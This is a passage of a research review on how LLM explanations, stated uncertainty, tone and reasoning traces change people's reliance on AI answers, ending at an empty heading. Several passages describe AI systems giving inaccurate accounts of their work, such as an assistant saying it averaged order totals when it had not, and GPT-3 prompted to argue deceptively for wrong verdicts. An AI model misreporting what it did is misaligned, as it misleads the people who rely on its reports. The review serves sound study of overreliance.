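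However, models told to express doubt often added reasons for it, so the phrase was not always the only thing that changed. In one physics question, two carts collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they then have the same velocity. Its doubtful version added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Some readers may have lost confidence because of this false objection rather than the words "not completely sure". The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain only the phrase and the answer.

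Wording that changes readers' confidence is useful only if it tracks the accuracy of the answers. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by keeping only the estimates in their existing data for which the phrase happened to match the model's probability, so that "not sure" went with low probabilities and "sure" with high ones. On these estimates, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap were smaller than with ordinary explanations. This was a simulation rather than a new experiment. The researchers set the boundaries between low, medium and high probability with an optimisation procedure, but they report that the results did not depend much on where the boundaries fell.

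Matching the wording to the model's probability did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants got better at telling when to doubt the model, but they did not have better answers of their own. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they rejected the model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. A manager who doubts a figure is better off if they can ask an analyst.

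An interface can also express doubt outside the explanation. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three ways to express such doubt or make people think before accepting advice. Their 400 participants answered two reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which could be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice alone, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with highlighting on the words the model was least certain about, or as guidance that didn't state an answer.

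These measures reduced overreliance, but they also tended to make people follow good advice less often. Bo and colleagues conclude that the measures "generally fail to improve appropriate reliance", meaning relying on the AI when it is right and on oneself when it is wrong. Only the disclaimer helped, and only on the LSAT questions, where people made better choices and their confidence more closely matched their accuracy. The experiment included just two LSAT questions, so this result needs to be replicated.

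It is unsurprising that a standing disclaimer mostly shifts the criterion, because the same warning appears on right and wrong answers. It can help people tell them apart only by prompting them to check. Readers can check an LSAT argument, but many of the beans in the photographs were hidden. This may be why the disclaimer helped only on the LSAT task, although Bo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

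The highlighting does vary from one answer to the next, but of the three it had the smallest effect on reliance, and people liked the advice less with it. It also marks uncertainty about individual words, not about the claim they make. A word can be marked as uncertain because "roughly" and "about" were similarly likely, even when the model's confidence in the claim is high, and a false sentence can go unmarked because every word in it was highly probable. The statement "I am not sure that the answer is A" is cruder, but it is about the answer, which is what the reader needs to judge.

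Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they had been right to follow or reject the advice. They generally reported a larger gain in confidence when they had decided wrongly than when they had decided correctly.

### Persuasive tone

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters if an explanation presents the same facts neutrally or persuasively. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and judged either whether the person earned more than a certain income or, if the person was a student, whether they would pass a course. GPT-4o gave a prediction each time. One group saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

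Tone is hard to vary on its own, because a model asked to be more persuasive often writes more or makes a different prediction. Marusich and colleagues used only cases where GPT-4o made the same prediction under all three instructions, and checked that the explanations were similar in length and reading level. The text appeared word by word, which encouraged people to read it.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the expectation that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. Neither happened. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = .44). How often people followed the prediction did differ (p = .03), but the increase was clearest for the neutral explanation:

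| Compared with the prediction alone | How often people followed the AI |
|---|---|
| Neutral explanation | higher (p = .03) |
| Somewhat persuasive explanation | higher, but not significantly (p < .09) |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | no significant difference reported |

Marusich and colleagues report no significant difference between any two kinds of explanation after adjusting for the number of pairs tested. The experiment is therefore evidence that explanations increase reliance, but not that persuasive language increases it further. The extreme versions contained exaggerated and manipulative language, and the researchers suggest that people may have found them unconvincing. A moderately polished tone, closer to what commercial assistants produce, could still have an effect too small to detect with 80 people in each of the four groups.

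Marusich and colleagues compared how often people followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. Without an explanation, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups more. The researchers describe this as reduced discernment. This is the study's most direct evidence about wrong answers but also its least certain, because the analysis was exploratory rather than planned in advance, and the researchers show the result only in a chart, with no statistical test.

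They also think it may be why relying more on a fairly accurate AI did not make people more accurate. But the flat accuracy can be explained without it. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following its predictions five percentage points more often, whether they are right or wrong, would make people only two points more accurate, which is too small a gain for this experiment to detect reliably. The result is consistent with either a general rise in acceptance or a loss of sensitivity.

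Other exploratory results are slightly unfavorable to persuasive language. About 31% of people who saw no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but this difference could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide after reading an extremely persuasive explanation, even though timing started only once the whole text was on the screen.

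Participants learned after every case whether they had been right. Someone who asks a data-analysis assistant for an average rarely gets that feedback, so participants had a better chance than most users to find out how much to trust the explanations.

### Amount of reasoning shown

A product can show a model's whole reasoning trace, a summary of it or nothing. *Explaining Too Much* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared these options in an experiment in which 559 people each solved ten LSAT-style problems with an AI chatbot. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on five of the ten, which means a person who copied every answer would score 5.

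| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full trace, then answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting and exciting the chatbot was (−3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

The people who saw a summary and those who saw only the answer both used GPT-5, so a difference in models cannot explain the results. The summary made people trust the AI more and enjoy using it more, but it did not help them solve more problems. The 95% interval for the difference in scores is about 0.4 problems fewer to 0.2 more, so if summaries have any benefit on tasks like these, it is small. Summary readers also spent longer on the study, averaging 59 minutes compared with 43, although part of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

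People who saw the full trace solved fewer problems than either of the other groups and overestimated their scores the most. Some of the drop in scores may come from two other differences rather than the length of the reasoning. Users cannot see GPT-5's full reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. The two models performed equally well on the ten problems, but participants could chat freely, and the smaller model may have handled their follow-up questions less well. The researchers also hid the final answer behind a button so that people would read the trace first.

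The scores do not show how often people accepted wrong answers. The full-trace group's average is closer to 5, the score for copying every AI answer, but people could also score near 5 by rejecting right answers. Participants' own accounts give some support to the idea that they copied. About 35% of those with the full trace described using the AI mainly as a source of answers, compared with about 28% of those with the summary. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

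By contrast, the reasoning trace seemed to help in the study by Palod and colleagues. But their participants only had to say whether the AI's answer was right, while those in the LSAT experiment had to choose an answer themselves from several options. The exam study was also far smaller, so the disagreement may be partly due to chance.

Researchers also disagree about whether long traces tire readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance* (2025), people rated DeepSeek R1's raw traces as the hardest to understand and the most frustrating of the formats tested, and found summaries easier. Fernandes and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between their three groups, and participants who saw the full trace rated the reasoning at least as useful as those who saw the summary did.

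### Arguments that do not support their conclusion

Kim and colleagues' trivia players accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that readers respond to whether an argument holds together as well as to its length and style. Those contradictions were accidental, but a study of news headlines examined the quality of arguments more deliberately.

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans rated headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict and could then revise their rating. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some people saw only the verdict, and others also saw a supporting explanation written by GPT-3. The researchers call the explanations for wrong verdicts deceptive because they told GPT-3 to argue for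 the wrong side, but to the reader such an explanation looks the same as an honest mistake.

Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs, and explanations increased the change:

| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 (p = .009) |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 (p = .0001) |

In both cases the explanation increased the verdict's effect by more than 40%. This agrees with the findings on quiz questions, except that here people could compare the AI's verdict with their own first impression.

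Danry and colleagues then divided the explanations by logical validity. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be right whenever the explanation is true. For example, one headline was about a news channel's plans to expand. GPT-3's explanation for why the headline was true was that the channel supported Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both claims could be true of a channel with no plans to expand, so the explanation is invalid. When the verdict was that a false headline was true, people's belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower with an invalid explanation than with a valid one (p = .02). When the verdict was that a true headline was false, validity made no significant difference.

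These p-values are probably too small because the analysis treats 11,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 20 of them and the study used only 28 headlines. This may not matter much for the main effect of explanations on true headlines, which is strong, but the result for validity is based on only a few arguments and could easily disappear with a different set.

Even if people can notice invalid arguments, that would catch only some mistakes. An explanation can be valid but start from a false claim. For example, the shop's assistant might say it added up the three order totals and divided by three when it hadn't.

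The paper's title suggests that deceptive explanations change minds more than honest ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, which measures how far ratings moved in either direction. If people's first ratings already leaned the right way, honest explanations mostly confirmed them and had less room to change them. So the result does not show that deceptive explanations are better written or more convincing.

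An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), describes a larger sample of 1,192 people. About half of them judged trivia statements rather than headlines, but it reports the same effects for headlines, so it adds little evidence. Its sample trivia item also has the wrong answer. The researchers treat "the black box in a plane is black" as true and label an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but black boxes are usually bright orange.

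People's confidence in their own knowledge did not protect them from being misled. Those who said they knew more about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers.

### Arguments for and against the same answer

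Having a model argue both sides is the clearest test of whether readers take in the content of an explanation. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), using 100 questions about everyday life. They took the right answer and one wrong answer to each question, and had GPT-4o argue both for and against the plausibility of each answer. One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "bedroom" on the grounds that a bedroom is a private space, and against it on the grounds that many people share one.

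Participants rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it or both. The ratings made without any argument came from an earlier study. Half the questions were about social situations and the other half about general knowledge of the world.

| Argument shown | Social: right answers | Social: wrong answers | General: right answers | General: wrong answers |
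|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Readers responded to the side the argument took. Wrong answers scored about 0.9 points higher with an argument in favour than with one against, and right answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of argument, so differences in fluency are unlikely to account for gaps of this size. People were also judging matters of common sense, for which they needed little help from an AI.

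Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers but lowered those of right ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious can raise doubts about it. If a model argues that "bedroom" is plausible, a reader may infer that the answer is no more than plausible. However, the ratings without arguments came from a different study, so some of the change may reflect different raters. That problem does not affect the comparison between arguments for and against.

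If the ratings without arguments are comparable, every kind of argument narrowed the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers. On the social questions, the gap was 1.77 points with no argument, 1.03 with an argument in favour, 0.87 with one against and 0.97 with both. The general questions followed the same pattern. In the trivia and exam studies, by contrast, explanations did not seem to make people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. People in those studies had little ability to do so in the first place, whereas almost anyone can judge where a person might listen to the radio. A manager who knows the business well enough to find a figure odd may likewise become worse at judging it after reading a reasonable-sounding account of how the assistant got it.

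## Why would well-written prose make a claim seem better supported?

Psychological research that began long before language models suggests four reasons why narration might make a wrong figure easier to accept. People may take ease of reading as a sign of truth. They may accept a claim because it comes with a reason, without weighing that reason. An explanation may make them feel that they understand, so they stop looking for problems. They may also be following a habit that works with human colleagues, whose clear and confident reports often do reflect careful work.

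More than one of these four accounts could be true at once. When the shop's owner reads "I matched each order to its items and averaged the order totals", the sentence is easy to follow, gives a reason, describes a familiar idea and sounds like the work of a competent bookkeeper. But the evidence for the accounts varies widely in quality, and they have different implications for what should weaken the effect.

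### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether people treat it as a sign of truth. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile". Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read against a white screen, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often, although colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

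The usual explanation is that a statement is easier to process if a person has seen or heard it before. Someone who doesn't remember the earlier encounter may still notice the ease and take it as a sign that the statement is familiar and probably true. Repetition made statements more believable by about half a standard deviation in a meta-analysis of 70 studies by Dechêne and colleagues (2010). The effect of colour in Reber and Schwarz's experiment was about a quarter of that size, at 0.13 standard deviations.

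People also seem to learn the link between ease and truth. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016) trained people to associate easy processing with false statements, and found that this could reverse the usual tendency to judge easily processed statements as true. The reversal was harder to produce when the ease came from repetition than from colour.

*Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) describes sources of ease that include contrast, handwriting, fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. An AI assistant prints every answer in the same font, so if ease of reading affects how people judge its answers, that ease has to come from the wording. Applying this research to AI explanations therefore means assuming that clear wording affects readers in the same way as a well-chosen colour, which it may not.

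### The presence of a reason

An experiment at a photocopier suggests that people may hardly listen to reasons. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, approached 120 people who were about to use a library copier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard "because I'm in a rush", and others also heard "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

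| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% (9 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% (14 of 15) | 24% (6 of 25) |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% (15 of 16) | 42% (10 of 24) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. The researchers concluded that people follow a script ("favour plus reason, so comply") until the favour is large enough to give them a motive to think.

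The experiment is much weaker than its reputation. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) calculated that the 33-point rise for small favours, which amounts to five more people agreeing, has a standard error of 14 points. Across both sizes of favour, the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 points, with a standard error of 11. The difference in its effect between small and large favours is also uncertain, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman also criticises popular accounts that leave out the large favours and present "because" as a magic word.

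In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, a partial replication from 1985, Folkes found that the content of the reason did matter. People were less willing to give way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick", and two further studies did not reproduce the original result. However, Folkes did not use the original wording, and not wanting to wait is a selfish reason rather than an empty one. Ellen Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a fair reading of their data, but it makes the theory hard to apply without knowing in advance when people will think.

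Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and the third saw empty ones such as "Please enter your age, weight and height because the algorithm takes them into account."

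None of the ten people given no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of ten in each of the other groups. The typical response to "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with an empty one and 5 with a real one. Because the groups were so small, the researchers did not test the results statistically.

One of the app's supposedly empty explanations made a claim about the salad. It told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" since the algorithm had calculated it. The reason adds nothing, but the promise of the best result does. The four people in this group who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the word "since".

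Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which reviews this work, describes one study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. These explanations did not make people follow the AI more often. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and many people have strong intuitions about Eurovision songs. A manager who has never seen last month's sales figures has less intuition to rely on when judging an AI's analysis of them.

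### A feeling of understanding

The third account concerns what happens in the reader's head after a good explanation. It starts from an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil (2002). In the procedure that *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, people rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required real understanding, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts (such as capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta).

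Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) reproduced the basic finding in three preregistered experiments, the first with 240 people, in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. But after trying to explain how a zipper works, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. Discovering gaps in their knowledge of zippers would not by itself explain this, so the attempt may make people feel more ignorant in general.

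People in these experiments produce explanations, whereas users of an AI assistant receive them. Readers may be more prone to the illusion, because nothing forces them to find out what they have missed. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* makes this argument about online lessons, where learners may follow an explanation at one level and think they understand the underlying mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* describes a similar confusion between knowing what a device does and knowing how it works. The shop's owner knows what an average order value is for, and could easily mistake that for knowing how the assistant calculated it.

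Weisberg and colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one that merely repeated the finding. Half the explanations also included irrelevant information about brain activity. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The circular explanation was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the irrelevant information was that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe.

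Adding irrelevant neuroscience made circular explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not to 48 experts. All three groups still preferred good explanations to circular ones. As in the experiments on AI answers, readers paid some attention to the argument but could also be swayed by material that added nothing to it.

Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, repeated the study online with 430 people, from school pupils to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. The original study had found that it helped circular explanations more than good ones, but the replication found no sign of this. On a scale from −3 to +3, good explanations averaged only 0.89 and circular ones 0.20, and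 even some experts rated circular explanations highly.

Väth and colleagues ran a classroom version with a single example over many years, with 887 students. Adding neuroscience seemed to lower the rating of the good explanation rather than raise it. The explanation scored 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ratings varied so much from year to year that the pattern became stable only after about 400 students, which is more than many experiments on AI explanations include.

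Bennett and McLaughlin's (2024) meta-analysis of 60 experiments found that adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation had a mild effect on how people judged it. The effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfying the explanation was, or how well people felt they understood, than when they asked how convincing it was or had people reach a verdict as jurors. So an addition that makes readers feel better informed may do less to change their decisions. Pictures of brains seem to have even less effect. In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) ran ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found that adding a brain image had little or no influence on whether people believed the text beside it.

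### Equations and charts

Numbers and formulas in a data report may impress readers for reasons similar to those that make well-written prose impressive. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about criminal records and employment. One abstract, chosen at random, ended with an added sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Participants rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

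| Field of degree | People | Average advantage from the nonsense equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

Eriksson says the effect was absent among people with medical degrees, but only 16 participants had one, which is too few to tell. People who had read over 100 research reports gave the equation no less credit than people who had read 10 to 100. This suggests that practice in reading reports does not replace the ability to check the mathematics, although the experiment did not test mathematical skill directly.

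The equation's effect is also hard to explain by ease of reading. The equation raised the ratings even though it had no meaning in that context, so nobody could have found it easy to understand. Irrelevant neuroscience likewise gives the reader more to process. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* found that longer explanations were more satisfying and that adding neuroscience increased satisfaction separately, so its appeal is not only due to the extra length.

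The evidence on charts is mixed. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that trivial charts and formulas made people believe more strongly that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, ran four replications and could not reproduce the finding. Their experiments suggest that the chart helped people understand how effective the drug was, so a reader who becomes more confident after seeing a chart may have learned something from it.

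### A cue that no longer works

In the fourth account, readers are sensible people in an unfamiliar situation. In ordinary life, confidence is often worth following. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, studied the confidence heuristic, which holds that people are confident when they know they are right and that their confidence persuades others. In three experiments, pairs of people earned money by identifying a target together, but only one of them had strong information about it. The heuristic held when the targets were faces, and the effect was much larger with geometric shapes.

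*Confused about who to believe when information clashes*, an article in The Conversation, explains that the rule of giving more weight to confident speakers has a basis in game theory. If everyone speaks with confidence that matches how sure they are, and everyone weighs others' views by their confidence, the group ends up believing the right answer. The rule fails when speakers sound equally sure regardless of what they know.

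A similar argument applies to polish, meaning a clear, orderly and assured account of the work. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a polished analysis is right = odds beforehand × (share of right analyses that are polished / share of wrong analyses that are polished)

Suppose an office produces 100 analyses, of which 75 are right. If 80% of the right ones (60) and 40% of the wrong ones (10) have polished write-ups, an analysis with a polished write-up has an 86% chance of being right. One with a muddled write-up has only a 50% chance, so muddled writing is a useful warning. Now suppose a language model writes nearly all the write-ups, and those for the wrong analyses read as well as those for the right ones. The chance that a polished one is right is then 75%, but a manager who still treats polish as a sign of accuracy believes it is 86%, and almost never sees a muddled write-up as a warning.

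A small mistake of this kind can matter a great deal. In the signal detection model, suppose a reader accepts an analysis whenever the odds that it is right pass some fixed level. If the reader wrongly multiplies all the odds by k, then

change in c = −ln(k) / d′

If k = 1.25, the reader gives polished prose only slightly too much credit. With c starting at zero, this raises the share of wrong analyses accepted from 16% to 19% for a reader with a d′ of 2. For a reader with a d′ of 0.5, which is closer to that of the participants in the AI experiments, the share rises from 40% to 58%. The increase is larger because readers who can learn little from the analysis itself give more weight to everything else, including the prose.

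This account has the advantage of not assuming that readers are careless, but much of its support is indirect. The experiments on the confidence heuristic involved people talking to people, and they show that confidence is a useful cue without showing the same for good writing. Direct tests of whether good writing stops being a useful cue in AI text are hard to find.

### Which account fits the AI experiments?

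All four accounts can explain why people accept more answers, both right and wrong, when an explanation is attached. Comparing acceptance rates with and without an explanation therefore cannot show which account is correct. Studies that vary the explanations themselves are more useful.

| Account | AI result that fits | AI result that fits less well |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading | People accepted consistent explanations more often than contradictory ones | Long explanations raised confidence more than short ones |
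| Presence of a reason | A neutral explanation increased reliance, and a more persuasive tone added nothing clear | Contradictions reduced acceptance, and length mattered |
| Feeling of understanding | Trivia players asked far fewer follow-up questions after an explanation | They clicked on links only slightly less often |
| Lost cue | Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered confidence even when they did not track accuracy | Extremely persuasive language did not clearly increase reliance |

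The simplest version of the empty-reason account, in which any reason is enough, fits the evidence least well, because it implies that it would not matter whether an explanation contradicted itself. A weaker version, in which people respond automatically only when little is at stake, is harder to rule out because most of these experiments offered small rewards. If it is right, the effect should shrink when readers have more to lose from a wrong figure.

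The effect of contradictions also counts against the idea that smooth prose persuades regardless of its content. The contradictory passages came from the same model as the consistent ones and were presumably just as grammatical. A defender of the idea could reply that contradictions make a passage feel harder to read. This may be true, but it makes the idea difficult to test, because if "fluent" includes "makes sense", the idea is close to the claim that people are persuaded by explanations that make sense to them.

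The experiment with arguments for and against everyday answers shows that readers noticed which side each argument supported, but it doesn't show how carefully they weighed the arguments. Each argument could have made its own conclusion feel true, including the conclusion that the answer was implausible.

The fall in follow-up questions may not show that explanations end the search for problems, because many people who see a bare answer will want to ask "why?", and an explanation answers that question before they can type it. Clicking on a link is a better sign of checking, and the drop in clicks was small enough that it could be chance. In the exam study, readers called the two-sided explanations helpful in 72.4% of cases, and Palod and colleagues report that in those cases they judged answers more accurately than readers who found other kinds of explanation helpful. So people can feel that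 an explanation helped and still keep looking for mistakes.

The effect of "I am not sure" fits the lost-cue account particularly well, because people treated the phrase as informative, as they would with a colleague. But this result is about stated confidence, and someone could respond to an explicit warning without taking good writing as a sign of good work. And if assurance always helped, the most persuasive explanations should have had the largest effect. They did not, perhaps because people have also learned to distrust a hard sell.

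Experiments could separate the accounts by changing the reader's situation as well as the text. If polish works as a learned cue, its effect should fade after people see many well-written answers turn out to be wrong, much as the participants trained by Silva and colleagues learned to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. If the problem is a false feeling of understanding, asking managers to describe a calculation in their own words should make them less willing to accept it. This test would also need a group that explained something unrelated. Otherwise, given what Meyers and colleagues found, researchers couldn't tell whether the managers had noticed a gap in the analysis or had just been reminded how little they know.

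## When do explanations help people catch mistakes?

In most experiments so far, explanations made people more willing to accept an answer without making them much better at judging whether it was right. But some explanations help people catch mistakes, mainly by making an answer easier to check than to work out from scratch. Showing people the evidence without the AI's verdict can also help, if they know enough to use it.

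### Checking an answer instead of working it out

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, a person wants to know whether a maze has a way out. Normally they would have to search the maze, but if an AI draws a route to the exit, they only need to check that the route doesn't cross a wall. The same holds for NP-complete problems, a class of hard problems in computer science. Finding a solution probably takes exponential time, but checking one is quick.

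Many explanations don't let a reader check the answer the way a line through a maze does. Fok and Weld describe an AI that wrongly judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, which the highlight doesn't show. Highlighting works much better when someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI marks "born in Ulm" in a trusted source.

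Fok and Weld also reviewed 29 earlier comparisons to see whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five comparisons where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's recommendation and confidence score were enough to produce the improvement without the explanation. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, and the sorting involved judgement. For example, they counted written reasons as verifiable for trivia questions but not for logic problems.

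Spotting a wrong answer is also only half the job. If an AI is right with probability a, and a reader who can always tell when it is wrong then solves those problems alone with accuracy h, their combined accuracy is

a + (1 − a)h

Readers rely on an AI perfectly when they accept its answer if it is right and keep their own if it is wrong. With an AI that is right 10% of the time, perfect reliance raises a reader who is 80% accurate alone to 82%, and one who is 50% accurate alone to 55%. The second reader still gets nearly half the answers wrong.

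Fok and Weld think that, for a single decision, a verifiable explanation matters more than a faithful one. Suppose the shop's assistant had written, "I added the three order totals, $120, $80 and $40, and divided by three to get $86.67." That would not be how it got the figure, but the owner could do the sum, get $80 and see that something was wrong. The assistant's actual sentence was true but gave the owner nothing to check. With 3,000 orders, the owner could not do the sum by hand and would need something else to check, such as an explanation tied to the SQL that ran.

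Some checks can confirm an AI's answer but not disprove it. If the AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, one valid route proves little. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to all three.

### Mazes with the route drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which could be reached. The AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some people saw only its answer, while others also saw a route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

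In the first study, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in small or medium ones. This fits the argument, because solving a small maze takes little more effort than checking a highlighted route.

The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions, such as "left, up, right, up". In medium and large mazes, people accepted more wrong answers with the directions than with the highlights. An exploratory analysis found no difference between written directions and no explanation. The directions described the same route, but following them meant moving back and forth between the text and the maze.

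In a third study, the highlighting turned blue after the route crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. But only 15 people saw this version, and a real AI that could mark its own mistakes so exactly could probably avoid them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, although not always consciously. In its simplest form, this means a reader will check an answer if

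(1 − q) × L > C

where q is how likely they think the answer is to be right, L is what they lose by accepting a wrong one, and C is the cost of checking. (This assumes that checking catches every mistake.) An explanation can affect both sides. A highlighted route lowers C. Fluent prose may lower C as well, but it can also raise q. If it raises q from 80% to 90%, it halves the expected benefit of checking, so it would also have to halve the cost just to leave the reader as likely to check as before.

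In the fourth study, people also overrelied less when offered a larger bonus. The 114 participants solved some mazes for 50 cents each and others for one cent. This is encouraging for decisions at work, where a wrong figure can cost far more than 50 cents, although the person who accepts the figure does not always bear the cost.

However, the mazes made checking unusually easy. Every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, and participants knew what the flaw would look like. They had also practised with the AI and found out immediately when it was wrong. Someone reading an analysis may not know what a mistake would look like, and the narration may not contain any sign of one.

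Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, found that layout also matters when people check ordinary arithmetic. They asked 125 people to check worked solutions to school maths problems and find the faulty step if there was one. The solutions appeared in four layouts, all with the same steps.

| Layout | Error detection rate | Seconds per problem |
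|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 60 |
| Lines of simple code | 82.5% | 60 |
| Diagram linking the quantities | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The three interactive layouts also had colour-coded quantities and a summary of the problem, so the experiment can't show which feature helped. The researchers planted an error in 450 of the 500 solutions in their collection, so the results show how well people find mistakes when they are looking for them, but a manager reading a monthly report usually isn't looking for mistakes.

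### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

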